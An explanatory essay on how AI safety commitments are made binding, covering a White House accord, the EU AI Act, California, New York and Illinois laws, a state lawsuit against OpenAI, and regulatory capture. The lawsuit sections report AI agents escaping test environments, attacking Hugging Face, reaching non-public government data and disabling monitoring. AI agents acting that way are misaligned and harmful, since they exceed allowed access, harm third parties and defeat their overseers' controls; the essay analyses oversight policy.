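A company can promise to protect employees who speak up, or to let outside evaluators publish their findings, and later go back on that promise. The legal form of the promise determines what anyone else can do about it.

### Promises, published statements and duties

Suppose the company in the launch case announces that it will run its biology test five times before every release. If this is only a statement of policy, the company can cut the number to two next spring without breaching any legal duty, as long as it discloses the change. This is how Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

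If the company leaves the announcement on its website but runs the test only twice without saying so, a state attorney general or the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue it for deceiving the public, using consumer protection laws much older than the AI industry. Such a case depends on the difference between what the company said and what it did, so a company that promised five runs and did four is at more risk of a suit than one that promised none. The company's lawyers therefore have a reason to replace "five runs" with "appropriate testing".

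A legal duty applies to a company regardless of what it has promised. If a statute required five runs of a test, a regulator could ask for all five results and fine the company if one was missing. The company could lobby for a weaker law, but it couldn't change the law on its own.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. The text fits on one page, and The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of it. Each company undertakes to set up four layers of control:

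1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also ensure that models don't hack into systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and makes sure that problems get fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work.
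4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the outsiders, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

This is close to the three lines model, with an outside auditor added. But the Accord requires the auditor to check only whether the controls are "operating as intended". In the launch case, an auditor could truthfully report that the company had applied its 60% pass mark as intended, even if that pass mark was a bad one.

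The Accord also doesn't define "independent". Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* lists other omissions, including auditors' qualifications, their methods, whether anyone publishes their reports, and what the board committee must do about a serious problem. The four layers don't require the company to hold back a model until it has fixed the problem. No agency supervises the companies, and there are no penalties. Business Standard reports that Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but no court can enforce it.

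CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories met members of the administration's AI task force on December 3. According to the White House, the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by January 31, 2027. The auditors could therefore start work a month before they have agreed standards to audit against. The commitment about boards is weaker, since each company "will aim to" have an independent committee meet by the end of January to review its compliance.

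OpenAI's agreements with its four assessors and Anthropic's arrangement with METR both fit the third layer. But they grew out of promises the two companies had made earlier in September, so the Accord is probably only part of the reason for them.

The task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, also told laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The task force's own report on AI's risks and opportunities is due in February.

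In November, six governments and ten companies backed a separate declaration in Paris. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. Anthropic and OpenAI signed, but Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not. The text, reproduced in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), calls the risks of frontier models "inherently global". It is unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

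### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms that could spread across the EU. Following the EU's voluntary code of practice is one way to show that they are doing so. A company that refuses to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, has to show it some other way.

Signatories must assign responsibility within the company for overseeing systemic risk, managing it, supporting and monitoring that work, and assuring the board or a similar body that the work is adequate. They must also bring in qualified independent evaluators from outside, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has looked early and can't find anyone qualified. The second exception could matter a lot, because so few organisations can do these evaluations.

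California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. In September 2026, the governor signed two laws covering those who check developers. SB 813 sets up a framework for "independent verification organizations", private bodies that assess AI systems and must show appropriate expertise. Its author calls the framework voluntary in a California State Senate release. According to CIO Dive, AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for independence, transparency and integrity. Neither law imposes a general requirement that developers hire an auditor.

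Illinois goes further on this point by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a series of state laws that require safety plans and incident reports, and mentions Illinois as the state that adds safety audits.

| Instrument | Who it covers | Main controls | From | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Six signatories | Internal controls, checking team, outside auditor, board committee | Agreed dates from December 31, 2026 | None |
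| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers of the most capable models on the EU market; the code covers only those who sign | Assessment and reduction of systemic risk; under the code, named responsibilities and outside evaluation | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026 | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Published safety framework, incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use | January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
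| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Assessment bodies and AI auditors | Standards for assessors; register of auditors | SB 813 from January 2027 | No fine for a developer that skips a voluntary assessment |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Published safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours | January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Annual independent audits | Audits from 2028 | A breach is a breach of state law |

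SB 53 lets the state enforce a company's own promises. The framework it requires must describe the company's approach to subjects including internal governance, the use of outside assessors and the protection of model weights. The law doesn't prescribe a board committee or an audit team, so a company with weak governance can comply by describing it accurately. A company that writes down a demanding procedure takes on a legal risk that a competitor with a vaguer framework avoids.

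The company can also change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A change like Anthropic's in February would be lawful on those terms. The published reasons help outsiders object, but the law doesn't hold the company to its earlier promise.

Unlike most laws, SB 53 covers a developer's internal use of its models. A large developer's framework must address the risk that a model used internally gets around the company's oversight. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

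The duty to report incidents under SB 53 is narrow. Most of the events that the law counts as critical safety incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophe. One exception is when a model deceives its developer to defeat the developer's controls, but this counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. It is debatable whether the attack on Hugging Face, the most serious incident of the year, qualifies. Nobody was hurt, and the agents were in a test, although it was a test of hacking and not of deception. OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably argue that the law did not require the company to report the attack.

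### Enforcement so far

In Europe, the Commission has sent requests for information, the mildest of its powers under the AI Act. It can also conduct its own evaluation of a model, order changes and impose fines. In the United States, the FTC is investigating the industry but hasn't announced any charges. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) regards the Accord as a positive step and suggests that the FTC could punish a company for breaking its public commitments. That seems right in principle, but it is hard to prove that a company lied about having an "independent" auditor when the term has no agreed definition.

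The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also has conflicting duties, even if he owns no shares in AI companies. He is one of the four officials who lead the Super Intelligence Force, according to Crowell & Moring. The task force's job includes keeping America ahead in AI, and it needs the companies' cooperation, but the FTC may have to sue those same companies.

The biggest test is the lawsuit that California Attorney General Rob Bonta filed against OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16 over the attack on Hugging Face. Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to secure and monitor its tests, and that its public promises about safety and security were deceptive. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports the allegation that the company ignored or missed signs of agents escaping while assuring the public that it tested under strict controls and constant oversight. Bonta blames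 the company's culture, which he says puts growth and speed ahead of safety.

California has two claims against OpenAI. The first is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is that OpenAI has created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community or a large number of people. Both rest on general laws much older than SB 53. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models reached non-public data on Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

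OpenAI disputes the state's account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit seems to single out the company over a problem every major laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and fix the problem, including by publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

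Bonta wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation he proves. He says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, the penalties would total $400,000. If it instead counted one violation for each of a million customers who had read a misleading statement, the penalties would total $2.5 billion per defendant. The other remedies could matter more. The state wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force the company to install monitoring systems and secure its test environments.

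The deception claim will depend on exactly what OpenAI told the public. The company has admitted that its automatic monitors did not cover the evaluations in which agents attacked Hugging Face. That admission helps Bonta if OpenAI had said it monitored all such tests, but much less if it had promised only "robust safeguards". This gives companies another reason to word their commitments vaguely.

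The suit may also discourage candour. The figure of 80 incidents came from OpenAI, and Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes Bonta citing two of the company's own publications against it. In one, OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to disable monitoring. Lawyers at another laboratory could conclude that looking for fewer incidents is safer. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by setting lower penalties for faults a company reports promptly and higher ones for faults it hides, much as US aviation does for pilots.

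California attorney general Rob Bonta has had some leverage over OpenAI since 2025, when his office cleared the company's restructuring. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report, says that OpenAI signed a binding agreement with him that included an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. OpenAI can't withdraw from that agreement just by changing a policy on its website. However, the agreement binds only OpenAI, because no other company needed the attorney general's permission to restructure.

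Several states have sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on its users. Florida sued first, in June. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, accuses the company of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings. By mid-November at least eight states were suing over harm to children, dangerous medical advice and similar complaints. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them.

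### Regulatory capture

Regulators can have conflicts of interest too, and the companies they regulate have an incentive to exploit them. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. Under this definition, a bad law that legislators write without industry influence is a mistake rather than capture, and a good law that a company lobbied hard for isn't capture either.

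Most people who apply the term "regulatory capture" to AI mean an older theory, in which established firms ask for strict rules that newcomers can't afford. Wei and colleagues also apply it to the opposite case, in which companies get weak rules or none.

Researchers held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewees, mostly in the United States, included a congressional staffer, academics, think tank staff and grantmakers. None worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed them a table of ways in which industry might influence policy and asked which mattered most at the time. Agenda-setting, or influencing which problems policymakers discuss, came up in 15 interviews and direct advocacy in 13. Influence over academics came up in 10, and control over the information policymakers receive in nine. Influence through the media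 and through the companies' high status each came up in seven.

Most of the experts worried that industry would get regulation too weak, not that large companies would use strict rules to shut out small ones. Most also thought that industry had not yet captured US policy. The counts are a rough guide, because people shown a list tend to recognise things on it, and the sample left out the people accused of influencing policy. The interviews are also nearly three years old, and the United States then had hardly any frontier AI law for industry to capture.

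The experts named 14 goals for AI regulation, including preventing harm and competitiveness. A light rule may look like good policy to someone who cares most about competitiveness and like capture to someone who cares most about preventing harm. Wei and colleagues also warn that companies sometimes accuse others of capture because it suits them.

SB 53 is a good test of claims about regulatory capture because Anthropic endorsed it. The older theory, that large companies support regulation to burden smaller rivals, fits badly because the $500 million revenue threshold spares small developers most of the duties. The worry about weak rules fits better, since lawmakers removed a requirement for independent audits shortly before Anthropic endorsed the bill. But the governor had vetoed a stricter bill the year before and might have vetoed this one with the audits in it. To show capture, a critic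 would need evidence that industry got the requirement removed and that a law with audits could have passed.

California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) analyses a version of the bill that would have given developers civil immunity for harm caused by a model if a private body had certified it. In the launch case, an assessor who saw only the 57% might have certified the model. If someone then used the model to help make a weapon, the victims could have lost their right to sue. By the time the governor signed the bill, its author was describing it as a voluntary framework for independent assessments. The legislature had more than a year to examine the idea in public, as lawmakers should.

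The federal government has worked more privately. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others met officials at the White House to settle how the government would deal with frontier models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller laboratories were unhappy about rules they couldn't read. Secrecy may be justified when a rule describes how to test for cyberattacks, but it also stops outsiders from checking whether the companies at the meeting got an exemption.

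The laboratories have made early proposals of their own. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examines line by line a blueprint for federal law that OpenAI published on June 2, a day after a presidential order on frontier AI and in the same week that Sam Altman met congressional leaders. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all praised the president's order. Whoever supplies the first draft has a lot of influence over what everyone else argues about, though none of this is improper.

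The companies' best answer is that they have the expertise. Most people who understand how an agent escapes from a test environment work at AI laboratories, and a legislature that refused to listen to them would write rules that didn't work. Wei and colleagues accept this, and regard some industry participation as inevitable and desirable. The US government's testing centre is small, so officials will often have to consult the companies.

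Officials can use a company's knowledge without letting the company choose the rule. They can ask for written comments and publish them, compare what several laboratories say about the same question, and hire people who don't depend on the companies. A government that can't tell whether a company's technical objection is true has no good way to reject it. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, along with independent funding and stricter ethics rules.

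### Should the four layers become law?

The Accord itself says that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". According to Crowell & Moring, Congress is already considering the FRONTIER Act, which has similar requirements for risk management, corporate governance and outside evaluation.

The main argument for a law is that signatories can abandon a voluntary commitment. Presidents have collected such promises before, and in 2023 President Biden got safety commitments from a similar group of companies. A company is most likely to break a promise when keeping it would put the company at a disadvantage, for example when a rival is about to release a better model and the auditor wants another six weeks. A law would hold the rival to the same six weeks, which weakens the argument that a careful company only lets a careless one get ahead. It would also apply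 to companies that never signed.

Codification could also reduce the companies' antitrust risk. They have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and competitors who agree on how they will do business can break antitrust law. Plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow development. If a statute or an agency set the standards, the companies would have less need to agree on them privately.

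Opponents of mandatory audits can reply that nobody yet knows how to audit a frontier model well. A law written now might require methods that will be obsolete in two years, while companies spend their safety budgets on documents that satisfy an inspector. There are also very few qualified auditors. If 20 companies had to hire one next month, some would end up with firms that had never tested a model for dangerous capabilities, and a clean report from such a firm would be worse than no report. Industry would lobby over every clause, and a weak federal law might override stronger state laws such as Illinois's.

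The point about methods is a good argument against a detailed law but not against a short one. As Mondaq points out, a requirement to have controls and independent tests should stay useful longer than technical rules about how to build a model. The shortage of auditors is a reason to give advance notice of audits, as Illinois has done by starting its audits in 2028. The risk that a weak federal law would override strong state laws is more serious, and a supporter of codification might sensibly oppose such a bill.

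Lawmakers need to set penalties as carefully as duties. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came to roughly $5 million an hour. At that rate, it would earn back the largest fine for a single violation of SB 53, $1 million, in about 12 minutes. The EU caps fines at 3% of the previous year's turnover, which for Anthropic would mean a cap of about $138 million in 2026 and at least $1 billion in 2027. Regulators rarely impose the maximum. In Gujarat, the plants that cut pollution most after honest audits were those facing the harshest penalties, which suggests that the size of the possible penalty matters as well as the quality of the audit.

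Congress could settle a few questions that the Accord leaves open without knowing the best way to test a model for biological risk, because it could leave the choice of tests to the auditors. A law could bar an auditor from selling other services to the company, entitle the auditor to the raw results, and require a public summary. It could also require the board committee to answer a bad finding in writing before the model's release. In the launch case, the auditor would see both the 57% and the 63%, and directors would have to sign their reason for going ahead.

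The companies' own deadlines will provide some evidence before Congress has to decide. By the end of January 2027, the six signatories should each have an internal team, an outside auditor and minimum standards for their controls. The Accord doesn't require them to publish the auditors' names or contracts, but if they publish both, outsiders can judge how independent the auditors are.
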